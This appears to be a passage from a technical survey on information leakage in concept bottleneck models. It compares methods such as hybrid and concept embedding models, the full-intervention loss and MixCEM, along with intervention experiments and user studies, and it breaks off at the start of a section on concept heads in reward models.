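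CREAM requires knowing which concepts are relevant to each outcome, and a missing link can lower accuracy. The extra computation is modest, with training taking at most about 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary CBM. The outcome loss still reaches the concept layers, so CREAM's links do not replace freezing. On the bird data, its concept accuracy remained well below that of the autoregressive model. A developer could impose the same links on the outcome head of a staged model to limit which leftover information the head can combine.

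### Hierarchical bottlenecks

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) uses a hierarchy to narrow the connections step by step. It addresses models that get their concept scores from CLIP, a pretrained network that measures how well images match text. These models stayed accurate with nonsense concepts when they had enough of them.

One method groups similar classes into a tree by clustering the average image features of each class. A language model proposes concepts, and each branching point receives a small selection of them. At each branching point, the classifier uses only that point's concepts to calculate the probability of each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path from the root, multiplied by a learned correction for that class. If the image features have 512 dimensions and a branching point has 10 concepts, the decision there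 can use at most 10 directions in the feature space, whereas a flat model with 512 concepts could use all 512.

Wang and Paschke report that the design matches the accuracy of flat models with the same number of concepts, benefits less from random concepts and uses fewer concepts per prediction. Soft scores can still leak information within each branching point. Because CLIP stays frozen, outcome labels don't change the scores, but they do shape the tree and the choice of concepts. The method builds on a frozen concept head and limits how much of its output each decision can use.

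### The methods compared

| Method | Route blocked | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard predictions | Small differences between scores | Accuracy when concepts are missing; rounding also hides doubt | Kalampalikis and colleagues: 57.7% against 91.2% for a soft joint model, where true concepts allow 60% |
| Autoregressive concept head | None alone; recovers accuracy that hard models lose | Roughly five to seven times the training time | Havasi and colleagues: 79.5% to 81.7% on birds |
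| Side channel, with decorrelation or random switching off | Reduces the need to hide missing information in named scores; limits duplicate copies of concepts | Part of each prediction has no named explanation | Kalampalikis and colleagues: 57.1% to 92.4%, with concept accuracy unchanged |
| Minimal CBM | Information in a score beyond its own concept | Accuracy falls towards what the concepts allow; γ is hard to tune | *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*: hidden information on MPI3D from 28.1% to 0% |
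| Information-bottleneck CBM | Intended to limit all image information in the scores | Uncertain mechanism; little effect on leakage under independent training | Galliamov and colleagues: impurity from 4.69 to 2.00 in a soft joint model |
| Leakage loss (f-CBM) | Outcome information in single scores | Uses outcome labels; misses codes spread over several scores | Moreau and colleagues: CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 for 0.2 points of accuracy |
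| Decision trees with soft extensions | Leakage outside marked leaves | Most of the accuracy advantage of soft scores | Ragkousis and Parbhoo: at most 0.23 bits per split in a staged model, up to 0.97 in a joint one |
| Fixed links | Use of unrelated concepts for an outcome | Expert knowledge of the links | Kalampalikis and colleagues: surplus from 30.3 points to 0 |
| Hierarchical bottleneck | Use of many unrelated concepts at once | A class tree to build; leakage remains possible at each branch | Wang and Paschke: accuracy of flat models with fewer concepts per prediction |

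## The case for keeping some leakage

Hard predictions and strong penalties limit a model's accuracy to roughly what its named concepts can support. In a 2026 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this loss of accuracy is often too large, and that developers should control where leakage goes instead of trying to remove it.

### The argument from incomplete concept sets

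I(Y;X|C) measures the information about the outcome that is in the input but missing from the true concepts. If each concept score contained only information about its own concept, the outcome head could use none of this missing information, however large the network or the training set. To predict more accurately than the true concepts allow, the model must pass some of it to the outcome head, which is leakage by definition.

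How much this matters depends on how often concept sets are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness the normal case and doubts that automatic concept discovery will end it. Models that take their concepts from large pretrained networks still perform worse than end-to-end networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that their concepts omit something. This is weak evidence, because a model can also perform worse if it predicts its concepts badly. The knee models, for example, have a concept set that almost determines the grade, and most of their error comes from predicting the findings. Espinosa Zarlenga's other reasons for doubt are more convincing. Automatic discovery needs concepts that people can express in words and a pretrained network that recognises them, which specialist fields may lack.

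The argument also assumes that losing accuracy is highly undesirable, even in exchange for interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in support, but how much accuracy is worth giving up depends on the use. A hospital might accept a large loss if doctors have to check every step, while a bird-watching app has little reason to. Where the concept set is nearly complete, staged training loses little accuracy, and it matched joint training on the knee data.

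### Two designs that let extra information through

A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled units, say 500, to the bottleneck, and the outcome head receives their values along with the named concept scores. These units form a side channel, which the outcome loss trains to carry whatever information helps predict the outcome.

An extra unit may not capture what the named concepts miss. Mahinpei and colleagues added one to their joint model with three independent concepts, one of which had no labels. The table shows how well the two named units predicted the unlabeled concept (0.5 is chance).

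| Model | AUROC for the third concept |
|---|---|
| Third concept unlabelled, no extra unit | about 0.75 |
| Third concept unlabelled, one extra unit | about 0.69 |
| Third concept labelled, with its own unit | about 0.65 |

The extra unit removed over half of the leakage that the missing label had added, but some leakage remained in the named units. The extra unit's average AUROC for the third concept was 0.4 ± 0.4. An AUROC near 0 means that a unit encodes the concept with the sign reversed, so the extra unit may have learned the concept in some runs despite the low average.

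Concept embedding models give the extra information a place beside each concept. As Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, describe the design, the network computes two vectors for "bone spur" from each x-ray. One vector, a⁺, represents a knee with a spur, and the other, a⁻, represents a knee without one. A small scoring layer reads both and returns the spur probability p, which the user sees. The outcome head receives the mixture

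p a⁺ + (1 − p) a⁻

To correct the concept, the user sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. If a⁺ = (1, 0.7), a⁻ = (−1, 0.7) and p = 0.1, the outcome head receives (−0.8, 0.7). When a radiologist confirms a spur, she sets p to 1 and the head receives (1, 0.7). Her correction changes the first number but keeps the second, which might encode a cyst. In an ordinary CBM, the same correction would overwrite the single spur score and any other information that had leaked into it.

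Training is joint, and at each step the model randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time (RandInt). When it does this for a knee with a spur, the outcome gradient reaches only a⁺, the vector for the true state, so training adjusts that vector to support the right grade.

On a CelebA task with six concepts and 256 classes, this design was about 5% more accurate than a network without concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained bird models on 28 of the 112 attributes and used each bottleneck to predict the other 84. The concept embedding model reached 94.3% and the hybrid 91.8%. They take this as evidence that the vectors are more interpretable, but a critic could see leakage, since vectors named after 28 attributes contain information about 84 others. Some of that information may be legitimate, because the true values of the 28 also help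 to predict the rest.

Concept embedding models improved as users corrected concepts, while jointly trained hybrids barely changed, even with RandInt.

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the representation of concept i splits into a part C̄_i, which a correction changes, and a residual R_i, which it does not change. R is all the residuals together. In a hybrid CBM, C̄_i is the named score and the extra units are a residual that all concepts share.

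Sufficiency requires the residual to contain everything about the outcome that the true concepts omit:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

Localisation requires the correctable part of each concept to contribute as much information about the outcome as the true concept does, once the rest of the bottleneck is known:

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". If the residual contains a copy of the spur, the named spur score adds nothing, so the left side falls to zero.

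In an invented example, spurs and cysts each occur independently in half of all knees, and each of the four combinations has its own grade. The grade has 2 bits of entropy, 1 from each finding. The model perfectly predicts "spur", a named concept, and "cyst" has no label. Both conditions then have a target of 1 bit.

| Contents of the extra units | Sufficiency, I(Y;R\|C) | Localisation, I(Y;C̄\|R) |
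|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Cyst | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Cyst and a copy of the spur | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only the second row meets both conditions. A model of the third kind would grade every knee correctly, but its outcome head could use the copy of the spur instead of the named score. Correcting the score would then not change the grade, which may be why corrections have little effect on jointly trained hybrids.

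### The full-intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second outcome loss, computed after writing in the true value of every concept. If g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck after these corrections, the new term is

L_int = Σ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

and the model minimises L_Y + λ L_C + λ_int L_int. The term needs only one more pass through the outcome head. It lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10%.

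The link to sufficiency takes three steps.

1. If corrections leave the residual alone, the corrected bottleneck consists of the true concepts C and the residual R.
2. If f is flexible enough, its lowest possible loss on this bottleneck is H(Y|C,R), the uncertainty that remains about the outcome.
3. This equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). Training cannot change H(Y|C), so lowering the loss means raising I(Y;R|C), up to its ceiling of I(Y;X|C).

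The proof doesn't cover localisation. In the example with cysts, the lowest loss is 1 bit when the extra units are empty and 0 bits in both other rows, so clean extra units achieve no lower loss than units that also copy the spur. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler of two solutions that work equally well. Once the true spur value is available in a fixed place, using it there should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

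One experiment supports this hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird network without any concept loss, but assigned one ordinary unit to each of 22 concepts and set those units to the true concept values when computing L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections. The units also learned to predict their concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.81 when no corrections were made.

Independent training is the limiting case of this loss. In an ordinary CBM with one score per concept, correcting every concept replaces the whole bottleneck with c, so L_int becomes Σ L_Y(f(c), y), the objective that independent training uses for the outcome head. As λ_int grows, this term alone comes to determine f.

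However, the limit does not fully reproduce independent training. L_int no longer depends on the concept head g, so g still minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C, and the outcome loss still changes its scores. Raising λ_int makes the outcome head treat a score of 1 as a true "yes", but g can still raise the spur score of a severe knee that has no spur. A developer who also wants the independent concept head must block the outcome gradient to g.

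### The test on birds with 22 concepts

The main experiment uses an incomplete version of CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of the 28 attribute groups at random, which left 22 concepts, and trained a hybrid CBM with 500 extra units and λ_int = 5. The comparison model is an independent CBM with the same concepts and no extra units.

| Model | Species accuracy | Average concept AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 47.6% | 93.90% |
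| Hybrid CBM with the full-intervention loss | 73.3% | 93.65% |

The hybrid identified far more birds correctly and predicted the concepts almost equally well. It also improved when users corrected concepts, and with all 22 corrected, it was still more accurate than the independent model with the same corrections. Those corrections had replaced every named score with its true value, so the remaining advantage must have come through the extra units.

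Espinosa Zarlenga also tested whether the two models use concepts in similar ways. Both have linear outcome heads, so each species has one weight for every number in the bottleneck. The table shows the average number of each species' five largest weights that a model shares with an independent CBM.

| Model compared with an independent CBM | Shared weights out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Another independent CBM, different random start | 4.45 |
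| Hybrid CBM with the full-intervention loss | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without it | 2.01 |

The hybrid could have given its largest weights to any of 522 numbers, but it gave most of them to the named concepts that the independent model also relies on. It did this only when trained with the new loss.

The SUN dataset has 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each, so extra units can memorise the training images. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the extra units at random in each training step. On a version of AwA2 with 9 of its 85 attributes, even a joint CBM without extra units became more accurate than the independent model when trained with L_int, but the joint model's accuracy fell as users corrected concepts. It could store information that the 9 attributes left out only in the named scores, so each correction erased some of that information.

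### When corrections still do harm

As Espinosa Zarlenga notes, meeting both conditions does not guarantee that corrections help, because the conditions describe the bottleneck, while the effect of a correction also depends on the outcome head. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can raise the expected outcome loss by any chosen amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

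A variant of the example with cysts shows how this can happen. Suppose the model now gets the spur wrong on one knee in ten, at random, and its extra units record whether there is a cyst and whether the spur prediction is wrong. Both conditions still hold exactly. The outcome head reverses the spur prediction on the knees flagged as wrong, and so grades every knee correctly. If a radiologist corrects the spur prediction on a flagged knee, the flag stays on, the outcome head reverses her correct answer, and the grade becomes wrong. Correcting every wrong spur prediction would lower accuracy from 100% to 90%.

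The full-intervention loss protects against this particular solution better than the definition does, because an outcome head that reverses true values has a high loss. But it only tests the model with every concept corrected, and a user who faces dozens of concepts will usually correct only a few.

The 2026 experiments used hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the full-intervention loss, complete correction was safe on average, but 91.2% of the orders had at least one point where the outcome loss was higher than with no corrections. Adding the penalty on harmful single corrections reduced this share to 51.4%. Most of the harm was small. With the full-intervention loss alone, the largest rise in outcome loss along an order averaged 0.0054, compared with a rise of 0.0198 after complete correction in models trained with neither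 the full-intervention loss nor the penalty.

In the same experiments, the full-intervention loss made the displayed concept predictions slightly less accurate. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the second penalty brought it back only to 0.146. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout, so there was no matching gain in outcome accuracy.

### What the metrics leave out

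The 500 extra units are the main difficulty for an overseer. They have no names, so she cannot check or correct them, and the evidence in their favour mostly concerns the other 22 numbers.

The overlap of 4.31 shows that the hybrid ranks the named concepts much as the independent model does, but not how far its predictions depend on them. A linear outcome head multiplies each unit's value by its weight and adds up the results, so many small weights can add more to a species' score than a few large ones. Five concepts, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 2, contribute 10 to the score, while 500 extra units, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.05, contribute 25. Unlike concept probabilities, the extra units' values also have no upper limit, so a unit with a small weight can still contribute a lot.

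A high concept AUROC does not rule out leakage either, as the one-dimensional example showed. The hybrid's concept head was trained jointly, so its named scores may contain species information in addition to what passes through the extra units. Computing Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores for the 22 named scores would test this, but the paper reports only accuracy, concept AUROC, corrections and weights.

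*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) offers a more direct measure of reliance on the extra units. Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the predicted outcome stays the same when the side channel is removed. If removing the extra units lowered the hybrid's accuracy from 73.3% to the independent model's 47.6%, at least 25.7% of its predictions would have to change, so the score could be no higher than 74.3%. A test set of 1,000 independent images is enough to estimate the score with at most a 1.4% chance of being off by 5 points or more. A high score is reassuring only if the named concepts are free of leakage, though, because a model that encodes the outcome in them can predict it with little use of the side channel.

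Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept set prevents any model from fully explaining its predictions, whether or not the model leaks. This reply mixes up explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's answer. Nobody can fully explain the species with 22 attributes that do not determine it. But a user can fully explain the independent model's answer, even when it is wrong, because it depends only on the 22 displayed numbers. The hybrid is more accurate, but its answers can't be fully explained this way. Espinosa Zarlenga's stronger argument is that a partial explanation is still useful, particularly if the alternative is a model that gets more than half of the species wrong.

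Critics and defenders also disagree about what good results under correction prove. Parisini and colleagues argue that a vector trained only to predict a yes-or-no concept can hold any amount of information about the outcome, and that performing well under correction does not show that it holds none. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept both points, since the hybrid is meant to leak. Defenders accept a model if it predicts well and responds properly to corrections, while critics also require that someone can say what each number means.

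Shortcut learning is a more serious objection. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Suppose a specialist clinic, where most patients have severe arthritis, prints a small mark on its x-rays. The mark predicts the grade, so extra units that detect it increase I(Y;R|C) and lower the full-intervention loss. Sufficiency requires the residual to keep all the outcome information in the input, whether it comes from cysts or printed marks.

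Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks, not only concept models. Shortcuts do arise in all neural networks, but a strict bottleneck can keep some of them away from the outcome head, since a printed mark can influence the grade only by changing the score of a named finding. A side channel removes this barrier, so developers should count the added risk against the design. The risk becomes visible when the data change, for example when the clinic stops printing its mark.

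### Which leakage staged training is meant to prevent

Much of the disagreement goes away once the location of the leakage is clear. The extra units of a hybrid CBM are a labelled side channel, so the spur score can still mean "spur". The contents of these units are unknown, but the developer can tell the user that they exist, measure how much the prediction depends on them and switch them off.

Leakage inside a named concept is different because the name misdescribes what the score encodes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* explains why this undermines corrections. To correct a spur score, the user needs to know which value means "spur present", but if the score also encodes severity, no single value is right. In the invented set of 100 knees, a spur scored 0.95 on a severe knee and 0.85 on a mild one.

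Staged training is meant to keep the outcome loss from putting information into the named concept scores. Whether the outcome head should also have a side channel is a separate choice of architecture. The case for benign leakage is strongest when the named scores contain only information about their concepts and a side channel carries the rest, because this arrangement conflicts least with staged training.

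Concept embedding models fall between the two. The definition of benign leakage allows a residual inside each concept's own vector, so a vector called "bone spur" may contain information about cysts. A correction preserves that information, as in the numerical example, but the user sees only the spur probability and can't tell that the vector holds anything else. Joint training also lets the outcome loss shape both vectors and the probability, so these models lack the protection of a frozen concept head. Their measured leakage was high at every setting.

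A developer can also combine the two by freezing the concept head and then training the side channel as a separate network. The extra units must be trained in this second stage because, as Mahinpei and colleagues point out, the missing concepts have no labels. Under the full-intervention loss, f then receives the true concepts, and the extra units supply what those concepts omit.

The paper's experiments do not include this combination. The closest design is a residual post-hoc CBM, which adds named concepts and a side channel to a network already trained to classify species, so its trunk does not meet the conditions for clean staging. Testing this combination on the 22-concept bird task would show how much of the hybrid's 25.7-point advantage remains when no outcome gradient can reach the named scores. Much of it could remain, because the side channel would receive the same images.

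## What interventions and changed data reveal about the training order

To check whether the outcome head uses a concept as its name implies, a developer can replace the predicted concept value with the true one and see whether the outcome prediction improves. The developer can also test the model on images unlike its training data, where leaked information may no longer reliably predict the outcome. Both tests can help developers choose between joint, staged and independent training, but the same scheme does not always do best on both.

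### What a correction tests

If the outcome head f uses the spur score only as a measure of spurs, replacing a wrong score with the true value should usually make the predicted grade more accurate, and confirming a correct score should change little. If f also relies on other information in the score, the correction removes that information and can make the predicted grade less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore describes the response to corrections as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

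When a user corrects every concept in an ordinary CBM, the prediction becomes f(c), the outcome head applied to the true concepts, and no longer depends on the image or the concept head g. Independent training fits f to these true concepts, so no other scheme with the same form of outcome head can achieve a lower outcome loss on the training data after full correction. Staged and independent training produce the same g, so any difference in how they respond to corrections comes from f.

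A staged model can respond poorly even when nothing has leaked. Suppose that in the invented set of 100 knees, all 50 severe knees have a narrowed joint space and no mild knee does. As before, 40 severe and 10 mild knees have a spur. The concept head passes hard predictions to the outcome head. It recognises every spur but is right about narrowing on only 60% of knees, with random errors.

| Outcome head | Correct grades without corrections | Correct grades with both concepts corrected |
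|---|---|---|
| Staged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Independent | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The staged head learns to rely on the spur because predicted narrowing is unreliable, and it still relies on the spur when a radiologist supplies the true narrowing. The independent head learns that narrowing determines the grade, a rule that works perfectly when the radiologist supplies the narrowing but badly when the model predicts it.

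In the example, the staged head falls 20 points short of what the true concepts allow, even though there is no leakage. Parisini and colleagues' claim that poor performance under correction always means leakage is therefore too strong for staged models. A good response doesn't rule leakage out either, because an independently trained f can respond perfectly while the soft scores displayed to the user still contain information about severity. The test also does not show which concept leaks, or whether the leaked information concerns the outcome or another concept.

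### Corrections on the knee x-rays

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist by copying true readings from the dataset into the model. They ranked the ten findings by how much correcting each one alone improved grade predictions on validation patients, then corrected them in that order on every test knee. Correcting two findings lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent model had the lowest error when all ten findings were corrected, but did slightly worse than the other models when none were. Koh and colleagues attribute both results to the mismatch between predicted and true findings. Margeloiu and colleagues reprint the figure with a caption that reverses the ranking, but they agree in their text that joint and staged models respond less well to corrections.

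Correcting the findings can reduce error substantially. Margeloiu and colleagues' independent model had an error of 0.44, while their concept oracle, which amounts to the same model with all ten findings corrected, had an error of 0.16.

How a joint model responds to interventions depends heavily on the concept weight λ. When given true findings, the main joint model (λ = 1) improved, while the control model (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse. This is evidence against joint training with a low concept weight, but not against joint training in general.

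The form of the outcome head also affects how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues replaced their three-layer head with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even though outcome and concept accuracy before any correction were similar. They could not explain the difference. One possibility is that errors in the predicted findings obscure the exact rule that links findings to grades, so a linear head does about as well as a more flexible one until the true values replace the predictions. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot infer from accuracy alone how a model will respond to corrections.

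The simulated gains are probably optimistic because the copied readings include zeros that stand in for missing ones, so a correction can also give the outcome head information about the grade. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, partly because most of the readings came from a single radiologist, but note that only a study with real users could establish this.

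### Corrections on the birds

For the birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together because they assumed that a person asked about wing colour would name the colour instead of answering a separate question about each possible colour. They chose the groups in random order. Accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several groups, probably because many of the questions were irrelevant to the bird in the picture. If an attribute was not visible in the photograph, they entered "no" for it, regardless of the species label.

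The independent model again responded best to corrections. The main joint model, whose outcome head receives raw scores, was the only one that corrections did not help. A joint model that passed probabilities responded better, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the main joint model. Part of the main joint model's poor response therefore comes from the form of its scores rather than the outcome gradient. Correcting raw scores replaces them with extreme percentile values, which the outcome head may rarely have received together.

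The staged bird model has the same disadvantage, because its outcome head also receives raw scores, while the independent model's head receives ones and zeros. The bird result therefore favours independent training as Koh and colleagues implemented it, but it does not show how a staged model whose outcome head receives probabilities would compare.

All of these corrections also used species-level labels, so each one gave the model information about what is typical of the bird's species, which a person looking at the photograph might not be able to see. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the results are optimistic for this reason and because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

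### Birds with their own labels

A researcher repeated the bird experiment without the majority vote. Each photograph kept the attributes its own annotator had marked, so a model could no longer infer every concept label from the species.

| Training | Species accuracy, predicted concepts | Species accuracy, true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
| Staged | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | 40% to 50% |

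Replacing predicted concepts with true ones reduced the staged model's accuracy by about 10 points and the joint model's by about 55. Some of the staged model's loss may come from noise in individual annotations rather than leakage, since a head trained on a network's smoother predictions may perform poorly on noisy inputs. But the joint model received the same annotations, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a loss more than five times as large.

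This result is the clearest evidence from the intervention experiments for staged over joint training. It also shows a limit of independent training, whose outcome head did best with true concepts but was almost useless with predicted ones. The researcher attributes this to severe overfitting. A user who could correct only a few attributes would do better with the staged model.

The results are preliminary, and the researcher stopped training after a fixed 150 passes. Models that give the concepts more weight learn more slowly, so the staged model might have improved with longer training.

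To test how the joint models store the extra information, the researcher trained two of them from the same pretrained trunk but with different random starting weights in the new layers. Passing one model's concept scores to the other's outcome head barely reduced accuracy, so the two models had encoded the extra information in much the same way. Models trained without a pretrained trunk did not share an encoding.

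The staged model's outcome head even identified species better from a joint model's concept scores, which it had never been trained on, than from those of its own concept head. Joint training had apparently changed when each concept switched on, in ways that an outcome head could use without learning a new encoding. The choice of which head to freeze therefore matters, because if outcome gradients retrain the concept head g, the concept scores can pick up information about the species even when the outcome head f is frozen.

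The scores that joint training changed most tended to be for concepts whose labels seldom vary, such as attributes that few birds have. A staged model makes little use of these scores, so they can carry other information. The pattern was stronger in some models than in others, but it suggests that a developer looking for leakage should check rare concepts early.

### Birds on shuffled backgrounds

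Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when a misleading pattern in the training data disappears. They made a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. They then reassigned the backgrounds for the test images, where robins might appear on grassy plains.

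| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no concepts | 62.7% | none |
| Joint | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Staged | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 48.2% | 7.2% |

All three concept models made far fewer errors than the end-to-end network. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so the concept appears against several backgrounds in the training images and is less strongly linked to any one of them. They add that the benefit depends on the concepts and on how the data changes, and that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help.

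Training order made little difference on this test. The joint and staged models differ by 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs, and the joint and independent models tie. On ordinary bird photographs, the joint model is about 4 points more accurate than the other two, but that advantage did not carry over. This is a mild reason for caution about joint training, though the models in the two experiments were trained on different images.

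The test is a poor test of freezing because the concept labels are assigned by species. In the training images, the background reveals the species, and the species determines all 112 concept labels. A concept head trained only on concept labels can therefore learn to use the background too. The staged model's concept error is 7.2%, about twice its error on ordinary birds. A fairer test would label each photograph individually, so that the background predicted the species much better than it predicted the concepts.

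### Leakage poisoning

Changed data can also undermine users' corrections. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied models that let extra information reach the outcome head through side channels or concept vectors. This information remains after a correction, which helps on familiar images. On an unfamiliar image, it can be unlike anything in the training data. It can then mislead the outcome head even after a user has corrected every concept, a problem the paper calls leakage poisoning.

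In the earlier concept embedding example, when a radiologist confirmed a spur, the outcome head received (1, 0.7), where the first number represented the spur and the second might encode a cyst. Suppose the head adds the two numbers and predicts severe arthritis if the total is positive. On a normal x-ray, the total is 1.7, so the model predicts severe arthritis. On a grainy x-ray of the same knee, the second number might come out as −3, far outside its usual range. Confirming the spur then gives (1, −3), a total of −2, and the model predicts mild arthritis. In an ordinary CBM, the same correction sets the spur score to 1 on both x-rays, so that score carries no other information from the image.

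Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random black and white specks to test images, corrupting at most 10% of the colour values. As they corrected more concepts, the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model on noisy images approached its accuracy on clean ones, and matched it once every concept was correct. The accuracy of a concept embedding model on noisy images remained well below its accuracy on clean ones.

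Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for concept-based classifiers. After a user corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those corrected values and not the image, whatever the test images look like. To estimate the standard, a separate network was trained on true concepts, with a random quarter of them hidden at each step so that it could make predictions from any subset.

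MixCEM is designed to keep the extra information only when the image looks familiar. Each concept has one vector for "yes" and another for "no", both the same for every image. The network adds to each an image-specific vector multiplied by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy in bits of the predicted concept probability p.

| Predicted probability of a spur | Share of the image-specific vector that remains |
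|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 53% |
| 0.50 | 0% |

Noisy images make concept predictions less certain, which reduces the influence of the image-specific vectors. Training randomly switches off some of these vectors. It also adds a loss, similar to the full-intervention loss, for predicting the outcome from only the fixed vectors and the true concepts.

On the bird task with 22 concepts, MixCEM matched the concept embedding model on clean images, with species accuracy of 74.5% against 74.4%. With 5% noise and no corrections, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 29.7% and the concept embedding model's to 24.1%. MixCEM gained more from corrections on noisy images in every task. It met the minimum standard in most tasks, but fell below it on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the concept labels are unreliable.

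In a harder test, the models learned from groups of 11 handwritten digits and were tested on house numbers photographed from the street. Five digits in each group had concept labels, and the models had to decide whether all 11 added up to more than a quarter of the maximum possible sum. With all five labelled digits corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than the concept embedding model's.

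MixCEM's protection depends on the concept predictions becoming uncertain. A small printed mark on an x-ray might add misleading information to the image-specific vector without making the spur any harder to recognise, and the network would then let that information through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point out that a user cannot correct a concept if the image is too damaged for a person to judge.

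Most of these comparisons give little evidence about training order, because MixCEM and the ordinary CBM in the main experiments were both trained jointly, the latter passing probabilities. An appendix adds staged, independent and raw-score joint models. MixCEM outperformed all of them when users corrected concepts, on both clean and noisy images. The raw-score joint models came closest to it before any correction, but when the concept set was incomplete, they lost accuracy as users corrected more concepts. That loss agrees with the 2020 bird results and is evidence against joint training with raw scores.

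Leakage poisoning comes mainly from the architecture. A model with a frozen concept head and a separately trained side channel would also be vulnerable, because the side channel still depends on the unfamiliar image after a user has corrected every named concept. A staged model without a side channel avoids the problem once every concept is correct. If the user corrects only some concepts, errors in the remaining scores can still cause the outcome head to predict wrongly.

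### When people make the corrections

The experiments so far assume an expert who always knows the right answer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two online studies of how people use such models in practice. After exclusions, 363 people in one study judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 people in the other decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

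Each participant classified ten items and received one of four levels of support. Bogani and colleagues chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
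| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, all three kinds of support improved accuracy. In the sparrow study, only the two that displayed concepts improved it statistically significantly compared with no support. But accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of support in either study, so the overall results do not establish that showing concepts helps more than showing a label alone, or that letting people change the concepts helps further.

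The evidence that corrections help comes from a further analysis of the sparrow study. Participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had detected correctly. They classified 88% of items correctly when they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% when they changed none. About a third of participants never changed anything. Excluding them raised the interactive group's accuracy to 86%, which was higher than that of the group that received only a label, by a margin that was just statistically significant.

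Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to interact may be more careful. They argue that carefulness is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. In that study, participants also changed wrong concepts more often than right ones (22% versus 9%), but changing concepts did not improve their answers. Bogani and colleagues suggest that corrections help when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to identify, which was truer of striped chests than of time pressure.

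In both studies, participants who used the corrections rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. Seeing the model get concepts wrong may have made them more sceptical, which could be appropriate when one prediction in five is wrong.

The study does not compare training orders, because Bogani and colleagues trained all their models independently. It therefore tested corrections where they should work best, with an outcome head that had learned from true concept values. Its results still show that the simulations are far from ordinary use, since even on the sparrows, participants left two-thirds of the wrong concepts uncorrected. The advantage of independent training is greatest when every concept is correct, so a developer choosing a scheme for real users should also compare the models after one or two corrections, including some that are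 mistaken.

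## Concept heads in reward models and safety classifiers

Developers also attach concept heads to language models, mainly when building reward models and safety classifiers. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model's outcome labels usually record which of two answers a person preferred. A safety classifier predicts whether a request is harmful. Leakage could make a score called "honesty" or "harmful intent" duplicate the outcome prediction.

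### ArmoRM

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model built in stages. It predicts 19 attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, and combines them into one score.

1. They took a reward model based on Llama-3 8B, which an earlier project had trained on people's preferences, and froze it as the trunk.
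2. They fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs to attribute ratings from eight datasets. Each answer had ratings for only some attributes, so the loss skipped the rest.
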